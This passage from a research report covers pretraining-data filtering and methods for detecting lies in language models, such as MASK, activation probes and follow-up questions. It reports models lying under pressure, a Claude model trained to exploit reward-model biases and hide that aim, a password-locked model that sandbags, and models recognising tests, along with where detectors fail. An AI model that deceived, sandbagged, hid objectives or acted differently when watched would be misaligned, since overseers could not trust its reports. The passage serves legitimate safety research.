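| Stop words | Pages that use common English words such as "the" and "of" at least twice | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Pages without too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the filters above and other similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that a classifier scores as high quality, without duplicates | 2.1% |

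A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to score new text. It can learn to recognize well-written pages, but a fluent article that blames vaccines for autism looks much like one that refutes the claim.

Other filters remove toxic or sexual text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined two word lists and two toxicity classifiers, using sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the share worth keeping may be lower across all the text these filters remove.

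The errors also affected some subjects more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual vocabulary matched 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A word list ignores context, so it can remove accurate text about a group along with abusive text. If that leaves a model with fewer facts about the group, it will guess more often.

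### What a truth filter would need

A truth filter would have to work on individual claims, because a page can contain one false sentence among fifty true ones. It would extract each claim, find reliable evidence and compare the two. Some claims also need a date, such as "Pluto is the ninth planet", which was correct by the usual definition until astronomers adopted a new one in 2006.

The filter would also need to recognise when a text mentions a claim without making it. A fact-check of the bushfire posts has to quote them, so deleting every sentence that contains the false claim would also damage the correction. A novel whose hero fears broken mirrors makes no false claim about mirrors, but it may still lead a model to associate them with bad luck. On disputed questions, somebody has to choose which sources count as reliable, which is also a problem for Musk's plan.

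No one seems to have published a pretraining run on a corpus filtered for factual accuracy. The closest work is probably *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which filters fine-tuning text claim by claim.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory of how much a filter could help. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text. Suppose the correct answer has a share p, and a filter keeps a fraction t of the correct statements and a fraction f of the wrong ones. After filtering, the correct answer's share is

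p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

A filter raises the share of correct statements, p, only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong statements than of the correct ones. In the mirror example, the correct continuation had a 30% share. A filter that keeps 90% of correct statements and 30% of wrong ones would raise that to 56%. A quality filter that keeps equal fractions of both would leave it at 30%, however much text it removed. If the text were already 94% correct, the first filter would raise that only to 98%.

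Filtering could therefore help most with misconceptions that most of the relevant text repeats, but an automatic checker trained on the same web text may mark them as true. A very strict filter may also remove every correct statement about an obscure question, leaving the model with nothing to learn the answer from.

*PretrainRL* (2026) advises against changing the corpus and proposes adding reinforcement learning to pretraining instead. In its example, "Brand A shoes are red" appears a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue", and a model learns to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. Both statements are true, so a truth filter wouldn't help, and the paper warns that altering the mix of text could introduce new biases. But its claim that noisy data isn't the underlying cause of factual errors is too broad, because in the experiments in the last section, many false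 answers came from statements that researchers had put in the training text.

### Removing a whole subject

Filtering has worked best for keeping a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a less dangerous substitute for those facts, they targeted the specialist biology in WMDP-Bio, an expert-written multiple-choice test.

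The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the data between models. Their filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on the subject they wanted to remove. The stricter version rejected every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining. In tests, the list caught 98% of documents on the target subject, but only about half of the documents it flagged were on that subject. A milder version sent the flagged documents to a trained classifier and returned those it classified as harmless to the corpus.

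The table shows the models' scores on two forms of the biology test and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

| Filter | Biology, all options shown | Biology, each option scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

When O'Brien and colleagues scored each option separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did better when they could see all the options together, perhaps because the wording of the options gives clues. On the original test, the longest option is correct 46% of the time. The team had tried to reduce this problem by dropping questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

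The filtered models also still knew less about the removed subject after considerable further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 24,000 papers on that subject, totaling 305 million tokens. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, all the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the original unfiltered model. By comparison, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining. One of these methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it processes unwanted material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' biology scores.

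The filtered models could still use the removed information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstracts were provided.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology by having Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixing the false versions into the last part of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their test scores. They suspect that the papers taught the models enough about the style of biology to exploit clues in the test. They also note that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so the errors probably didn't form a coherent false account.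 That would fit Krestnikov's finding that models learn a consistent false rule much more readily than scattered errors.

### Removing a false claim

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the models' knowledge of biology, as intended. Removing a subject from training data in this way replaces correct answers about it with hallucinations or "I don't know". A developer who wants truthful answers about vaccines needs a model that learns the subject without learning the false claims about it.

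A keyword list can't separate true statements from false ones, because both use the same words. *Deep Ignorance* used keywords to reduce the computation its filter needed. About 92% of the documents contained too few of the listed terms to need a closer look, and the whole filtering process added less than 1% to the computation used for training. A truth filter couldn't use keywords this way and would have to check nearly every document in detail.

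Filtering out false claims probably wouldn't give a model the same resistance to later training either. Someone who wants to restore the missing biology has to supply a large body of specialist knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it could be a significant obstacle. A false claim about a familiar subject, however, may be a single sentence, and the last section described how fine-tuning planted such claims even in models that had already learned the truth. If a chatbot can search the web, a page that the developer removed from the corpus can also reappear in its prompt.

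Filtering has been less successful against unwanted behaviour than against unwanted knowledge. According to Mohri and colleagues, Li and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove later. O'Brien and colleagues report that Li's team and another led by Maini compared models pretrained on filtered and unfiltered text, after giving them the same kind of safety training, and that those pretrained on filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts.

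O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't state the facts. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the behaviour from almost any text. The researchers haven't tested this hypothesis directly.

If they are right, filtering should work better against falsehoods copied from training data than against lies. A model has to learn a specific misconception, such as a made-up side effect of a drug, from that data. But it can lie by contradicting any belief it has, which requires no special facts.

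### Text about how AI systems behave

A developer could still try to make a model more honest by changing the text about AI in its training data. The web contains many stories and articles about machines that deceive people or seize power, and a model playing the part of an AI assistant might imitate those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of a corpus of about 550 billion tokens.

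Tice and colleagues trained one model on data from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI, as well as negative portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman characters. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They trained two other models on the unfiltered corpus plus invented articles, papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the tokens. One model's added texts showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

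The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a choice between a good action and a harmful but tempting one. In one example, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it serve the assistant's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action. The added documents described situations from the first group of questions but not from the second.

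| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% |

Filtering the corpus reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, but adding good examples reduced them by about 35. With the good examples included, filtering the rest of the corpus made only a small further difference. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such situations.

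The content of the good examples seems to matter a lot. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, but it worked much less well. This might be because the stories rarely covered the situations in the test, or because most of their text was about other things.

The advantage of the good examples lasted through later training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same conversations and then trained them to prefer better answers to worse ones. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained with bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one after this later training, similar to what Li and colleagues found with toxic text.

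The questions behind these figures cover deception together with power-seeking, self-preservation and other kinds of misconduct, and the models only chose between two written options, so the figures don't measure lying. Tice and colleagues also trained just one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary from run to run. Changing the training text about AI made almost no difference to scores on PopQA, a test of factual recall. The unfiltered model scored 11%, the filtered one 10%, and the models with good examples 10% or 11%.

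The bushfire experiment suggests that removing false factual claims from training data can prevent most copying of those claims. But the models got much better at stating how many people were charged only when their training data included the corrected posts.

### The cost of losing data

Filtering leaves a model with less text to learn from. Mohri and colleagues tested whether losing that text outweighs the benefit of filtering when computing power is plentiful. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, with and without each of five filters. In many runs, the model trained on the same text repeatedly.

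With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually beat all five filters. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million, and it still did worse than the unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on the unfiltered text as on text from the four looser filters. As in the proofs about limited memory, small models have more to gain from filtering.

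Even deliberately bad text did little harm to larger models. Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of documents to the training data: random strings of letters, and real pages with their words shuffled. After enough training, a model with 330 million parameters usually did better with the shuffled pages than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that the words are related.

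Mohri and colleagues compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb at several sample sizes to estimate what would happen with all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl. They project that the unfiltered text would outperform RefinedWeb at around 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest current pretraining runs, which they put at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The projection is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, about one 24,000th of the full collection. Until training reaches the projected scale, they expect filtering to remain useful whenever computing power is limited.

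All these comparisons measure prediction loss, not truthfulness, and in the mirror example the more truthful model had the higher loss. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections of relatively clean text. This makes the result more relevant to useful knowledge, but a model could predict that text well and still repeat misconceptions. They also used three tests of science and common sense, none of them designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and got similar though noisier results.

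They did check, on a small scale, how much false text Common Crawl contains. They searched for pages with keywords from MMLU exam questions and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages of each kind.

| Subject | Supporting | Refuting |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
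| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer. Of the rest, 6% to 8% contradicted it in the last three subjects, and none did in the first. Churina and colleagues' models seldom gave the false answer when a similar share of their training text was false, so copying would probably cause few errors on questions like these. But exam questions with rare keywords are probably not typical of the subjects on which people spread falsehoods. A similar count for the questions in TruthfulQA would give a better idea of how much false content there is to remove.

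Mohri and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not hold for false text that looks just like high-quality text. They expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it read this often enough. Their theory helps explain why false text differs from junk. A large model can process random strings separately from ordinary sentences because the two are easy to tell apart. But a fluent false statement appears in the same contexts as a true one, so the model can't separate the two as easily, and more computing power wouldn't necessarily help.

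### Text that survives removal

A model can sometimes produce a passage that was deleted from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu and colleagues removed passages that an earlier model had completed, then retrained models without them. The new models could still complete some of those passages word for word. In many cases, near-copies or overlapping fragments had remained in the training data.

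Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that some false content people place on the web would also survive standard filters. A filter that searches for known false sentences would miss the same claims worded differently.

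## How researchers detect deception in a trained model

The filtering experiments in the last section didn't measure lying. A model that gives a false answer may have copied or invented the falsehood without contradicting anything it believes. Researchers need a way to tell lies from other false answers before they can find out whether a change in training data affects lying.

### What a test needs

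The shop's sales assistant described earlier tells customers that a laptop's battery lasts ten hours but answers six to a neutral question. The neutral question lets a tester measure the model's belief separately. The tester also needs a reason for the model to depart from that belief, here the instruction to sell the laptop, and a control in which the same customer asks the same question without that instruction in place. If the assistant also says ten hours in the control, the cause may be the customer's wording rather than the instruction to sell.

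To separate honesty from accuracy, the tester must also know the true battery life. If the battery lasts eight hours, an assistant that believes it lasts six and says so is honest but wrong.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a missing control can distort a count of lies. The researchers collected about 200,000 answers from eight families of models, partly to look for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. At first they counted a lie whenever an answer changed to match the user's opinion. But some answers change at random, in both directions, when the prompt changes. If six answers in a hundred move towards the user's opinion and five move away from it, the opinion may explain only one of the six. The team then had GPT-5 review the candidate lies with full information about each case, and about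 25% of the labels changed.

Errors in the official answers cause a similar problem. Liars' Bench, a 2025 set of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes questions from WMDP, the source of the biology test in *Deep Ignorance*. If a model answers a question correctly when the wording is neutral but incorrectly when it implies that the user wants to cause harm, the incorrect answer counts as a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the official answers to the WMDP questions. The checking model disputed about 30% of them, and manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the checking model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the supposed lies may therefore have been correct answers.

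A model that clearly contradicts its own beliefs hasn't necessarily planned to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the examples of a stick insect, which fools predators by its shape alone, and a dog, which may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. But a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To tell a habit from a plan, a tester can change what the other party believes. If the customer already has the battery's specifications, saying that it lasts ten hours can't help sell the laptop, so an assistant that still says so is probably following a habit. Smith and colleagues want detectors for planned deception, since developers can find and correct habits by ordinary testing. The definition of deception used here covers both habits and plans.

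### Comparing neutral and pressured answers

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a large test this way in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a definite value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers neutral questions about the fact and separately responds to a prompt that pressures it to say something false. In one prompt, the model plays a campaign worker for Joe Biden, and a voter asks whether he kept a promise to cancel student debt.

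The model answers the direct neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Consistent answers count as its belief. Another model then reduces each answer to a value, and a program compares the values. An answer given under pressure is a lie if it contradicts the belief. Refusals, evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief go into a separate category. The program also compares the belief with the truth, to score what the model knows separately from whether it says what it believes.

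These results are for one model family, Qwen2.5. The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out refusals, evasions and cases without a belief.

| Parameters | Accurate beliefs | Honest answers | Lies | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
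| 7 billion | 51.6% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 63.7% | 28.7% | 43.9% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

The smallest model probably lies least because it seldom has a consistent belief to contradict. That can't be the only reason, because the last column also rises with size. Across 27 models from several families, accuracy rose strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score, the share of examples without a lie, fell (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between computation and honesty was weaker but still negative.

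Ren and colleagues infer that differences in honesty between models come more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from abilities acquired in pretraining. If they are right, cleaner pretraining text could make models more accurate without reducing the number of lies they tell. The correlations are only indirect evidence for this, because the models also differed in their later training and no one experimentally varied their pretraining data.

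With one response per prompt, the share of lies among leading models of the time ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. With ten responses per prompt, Claude lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples and Grok on 71.2%.

Few newer models have MASK results. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* announces a new round of tests to address this, but it doesn't yet give any scores. Hopkins and colleagues tested some newer open models on a mixture of scenarios, including some from MASK, and found that larger models generally lied less, with clear exceptions. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model lied in 42% of cases, compared with 26% for the 20-billion-parameter version. The relationship between size and lying that Ren and colleagues found in early 2025 may therefore no longer hold.

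Ren and colleagues checked their automatic labels in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand, and these labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it to step out of its role and say whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, not counting evasive answers.

A model that plays a campaign worker may be acting a part, like a novelist writing a liar's dialogue, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether such a model is trying to deceive anyone. The prompt may also change what the model represents as true while it plays the part. Ren and colleagues tried to limit both problems by leaving out obviously fictional scenarios and prompts that claim to present new evidence. But they wrote the intent to mislead into each scenario and didn't check whether the model had that intent.

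MASK also counts only false statements, so the sales assistant's true but misleading remark about complaints would count as honest.

### Follow-up questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) tried to detect a model's lies from its answers to unrelated questions. After an answer that might be a lie, they asked the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, returning to the same point in the conversation before each one. A simple classifier then used the 48 replies to estimate whether the original answer had been a lie.

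Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, instructed to lie about facts. To rule out ignorance, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under an ordinary prompt. They also put invented facts in the prompt, so that any different answer had to contradict what the model had just been told. The classifier, without retraining, also detected lies by other models, by models fine-tuned to lie, and by a model in a sales scenario. Even nonsense questions worked, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The researchers write that they don't fully understand why the method worked in so many settings.

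The detector's performance depended on the type of lie. Cooney and colleagues report that it reached an AUROC of 0.76 on lies that served a goal, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 76% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

### Consistency between repeated answers

Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal whether a model has any settled answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* explains, their method samples several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the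 semantic entropy is

−Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the groups. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "the city of Paris" are different strings but the same answer. In tests, this measure detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens.

When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. Three equally frequent answers have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1, which is a correct sign that the model was guessing. But if the sales assistant says ten hours every time, the entropy is zero, as it would be for an honest answer. It is also zero for a model that always answers "seven years of bad luck" when asked about broken mirrors. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only confabulations, which are false answers that are arbitrary.

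The method can miss hallucinations too. The model that always gives the same arbitrary date for a birthday has an entropy of zero, and the networks that Zucchet and colleagues trained were often confident about people who weren't in their training data. The method can also mistake lies for guesses, because a model lying about the Eiffel Tower's location may say London once and Rome the next time.

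Semantic entropy is still useful for deciding whether a lie is possible. If the model's answers to a neutral question disagree, it has no stable belief for a pressured answer to contradict. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* interprets incompatible answers this way, and the repeated questions in MASK also check for a stable belief.

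### Reading a model's activations

Researchers use probes to look for signs of a lie inside the network. While a model processes an answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the answer as a lie if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until known lies get high totals and honest answers get low ones.

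Several teams have tested a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. The Apollo team trained the probe to distinguish factual statements paired with instructions to be honest from those paired with instructions to deceive. They set the threshold so that it should flag 1% of ordinary answers, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of the lies in a role-playing test. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies each answer by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

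This kind of probe also worked less well on a different model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.96 for Llama 3.3. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained and tested the same kind of probe on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and got 0.70. Using only the last token of each answer raised this to 0.82.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detection methods on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to find out whether detection gets harder as models improve. They asked trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four methods generally worked better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but every lie in the test came from a prompt that requested or invited it.

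A probe may also learn something other than deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight existing linear probes on models that role-play people with false beliefs. It notes that the probes differ mainly in their training data, and that some probes presented as deception detectors effectively learned to detect lies. The difference between lying and deception matters because a lie can be harmless, as when a user asks for a wrong answer, and a true statement can deceive.

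Researchers now often train a detector on one type of lie and test it on others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes training probes on models instructed to lie about simple facts, then testing them on three other types of lie from Liars' Bench. Kretschmar and colleagues had found that earlier detectors performed close to chance in many of that benchmark's settings. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors tend to fail on new types of lie, particularly when the lie can't be identified from the conversation alone.

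Hopkins and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely above what they got by asking the original model. More varied training examples didn't help. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, which is another way of pretending to lack an ability. But training on lies about facts didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface features of each type of lie. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without any of this training when they asked it whether a conversation contained a lie.

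### Models trained to lie

A released model might lie because of its training, without any instruction in its prompt that would reveal the lying. Researchers imitate this by deliberately training models to lie. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one such model from Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025, and Wang and colleagues describe how it works. Marks's team first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score answers in reinforcement learning. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

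Cooney and colleagues point out that the model also exploited biases outside those 47. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 habits. When asked about hidden objectives, it denied having any and made up other reasons for the chocolate.

Wang and colleagues used this model and four other settings to compare ways of making models honest and of detecting their lies. Two of those four used ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 under pressure, and the other two used versions of Claude that the team had trained to conceal something. At first, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The most effective single remedy was further training on examples in which a model is told to deceive a user but answers honestly. This raised the rate to 52%, and adding a prompt asking for honesty raised it to 65%. The model with the hidden aim improved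 least.

The examples contained no information about the test questions, so the models couldn't have learned the right answers from them. The improvement is therefore evidence that the models already had the correct information when they gave false answers. It also fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples helped more than removing text.

Wang and colleagues got good results by showing a model its own conversation and asking whether it contained false statements. The average AUROC was 0.82, or 0.88 if the model had first been given the honesty training. Probes did badly enough in early tests that the team stopped working on them. The models had learned to lie about particular matters, but they generally didn't defend those lies when asked to judge them in a separate conversation. A model trained more thoroughly to deceive might defend its lies.

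In a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on Alibaba's Qwen to mention a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One type of model treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, it uses feminine forms and explains why in its written reasoning. When asked directly, it answers that it doesn't know the user's gender. The better of the two base models showed the expected assumption in 78% of new situations, which suggests that it had learned more than a fixed reply.

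The table compares three detectors on these models and on the same base models given a prompt that encouraged lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
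| Apollo Research's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe shows why both measures matter. Its AUROC of 0.75 means lies still tended to get higher scores than honest answers. But the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two groups. The probe did equally badly when the model got the secret about gender from a prompt instead of from training, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie in general. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused its decline.

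A fourth method, which had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's written reasoning along with its answer, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the team had kept only examples whose reasoning clearly mentioned the secret, which favored any detector that reads the reasoning.

This reflects a circularity that Smith and colleagues also discuss. To prove that a test model is lying, its makers must first find out what it believes, which is a kind of lie detection. So they can only build tests from lies that some method already reveals. If they skip this step, the model may not be lying at all. For example, a model that learns to call the sky green may come to represent it as green, as Slocum and colleagues' models did with many implanted claims. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of publicly available test models and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite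 of what they said.

Asking a model about itself doesn't reliably show whether it is deceptive, because some models confess to things that aren't true of them. The ordinary Llama 3.3 model, on which many of these test models are based, wrongly confessed on 4 of 22 questions about its aims and training, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective. When asked about four other traits it didn't have, it claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

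Casademunt and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3 models, which censor subjects that are politically sensitive in China. These models often make false statements about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the knowledge. Because nobody trained them for testing lie detectors, their falsehoods are a more realistic test than those of models made to lie for research. However, an occasional correct answer is weaker evidence of a belief than a consistent one.

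### How many alarms are real

Most of these tests contain about as many lies as honest answers, whereas lies may be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a developer checks 100,000 outputs, of which 0.5%, or 500, are lies. The detector catches 95% of lies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest outputs. It finds 475 lies and misses 25. It also flags 995 of the 99,500 honest outputs, so only 475 of its 1,470 alarms, or 32%, are real. If half of the outputs were lies, 99% of the alarms would be real. (The same effect made errors seem harder to detect in the larger DeepMind models, which made fewer of them.)

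If a share b of outputs are lies, and the detector catches a share c of them and flags a share f of honest outputs, the share of alarms that are real is

b·c / (b·c + (1 − b)·f).

When lies are rare, the false-alarm rate can do the most harm. If the detector caught only 73.2% of lies, like the corrected Apollo probe, 27% of its alarms would still be real. If instead its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 5% of honest outputs, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Most of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet flagged around 5% of its answers to ordinary requests. Some of those answers contained false statements, so the true false-alarm rate was lower by an unknown amount.

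The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how often a model lies. In the example, the detector flags 1.47% of all outputs. If its false-alarm rate were 1.47% instead of 1%, a model that never lied would set off the same number of alarms. To measure a lie rate of 0.5%, the developer would therefore have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely for the kind of conversation in question.

Alarms can still help people decide which outputs to read. In this example, about one flagged output in three is a lie, compared with one in 200 overall. Cooney and colleagues similarly think that current detectors could plausibly help as one of several ways to examine a model, but that they are far from reliable enough to support confident claims about what a model believes.

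### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. The introduction to *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model which recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The rate of lying measured in a test could therefore be lower or higher than the rate in ordinary use.

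Models seem to represent the difference between tests and ordinary use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could tell test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This doesn't prove that any model acted on the information, and the probe might have picked up a difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

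Ren and colleagues tried to make MASK harder for models to recognise as a test. People wrote its pressure prompts, and the team avoided stock names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", which make a scenario look invented. Recognising a test could also distort the evaluation of the detectors, if the lies a model tells in a test differ from those it tells in use. Cooney and colleagues know of no study that has examined this directly.

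### When measures of belief disagree

One of Wang and colleagues' settings shows how hard it can be to tell what a model believes. They trained a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Its correct answers with the password suggest it knows how to solve the problems. But it gives wrong answers in every ordinary context, so perhaps it doesn't recognise them as wrong there.

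The other evidence is mixed. When the team showed the model its solutions without the password and asked whether they contained false statements, its AUROC was 0.87. They also had the model write the user's next message, which led it to admit a mistake in 77% of cases where the solution was wrong and 40% of cases where it was right. Wang and colleagues consider this significant but not definitive evidence that the model knew its answers were false.

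Whether such an answer is a lie also depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues count it as a lie if the model generally represents the statement as false, even if the model is confused when it answers. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that the statement is false in the context where it makes it. A detector that reads activations during the answer can find only lies that meet the stricter definition, because in the others the model does not represent the statement as false while answering.

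Hopkins and colleagues describe a similar doubt about models' explanations of their answers. In one of their settings, a model picked a wrong answer that had a star next to it, then justified the choice from the content of the question without mentioning the star. Another model reading the whole conversation can detect what happened, but the process that writes the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. In that case, the false explanation is a hallucination about the model itself, and training the model to admit such lies would require it to report something it can't observe.

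## Experiments on fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on even accurate statements can make a model less accurate if they concern facts that it didn't learn in pretraining, as Zucchet and colleagues found with invented biographies. People can check a fine-tuning set more thoroughly than a pretraining corpus, but checking whether its statements are true would miss this cause of false answers.

### True facts that the model didn't know

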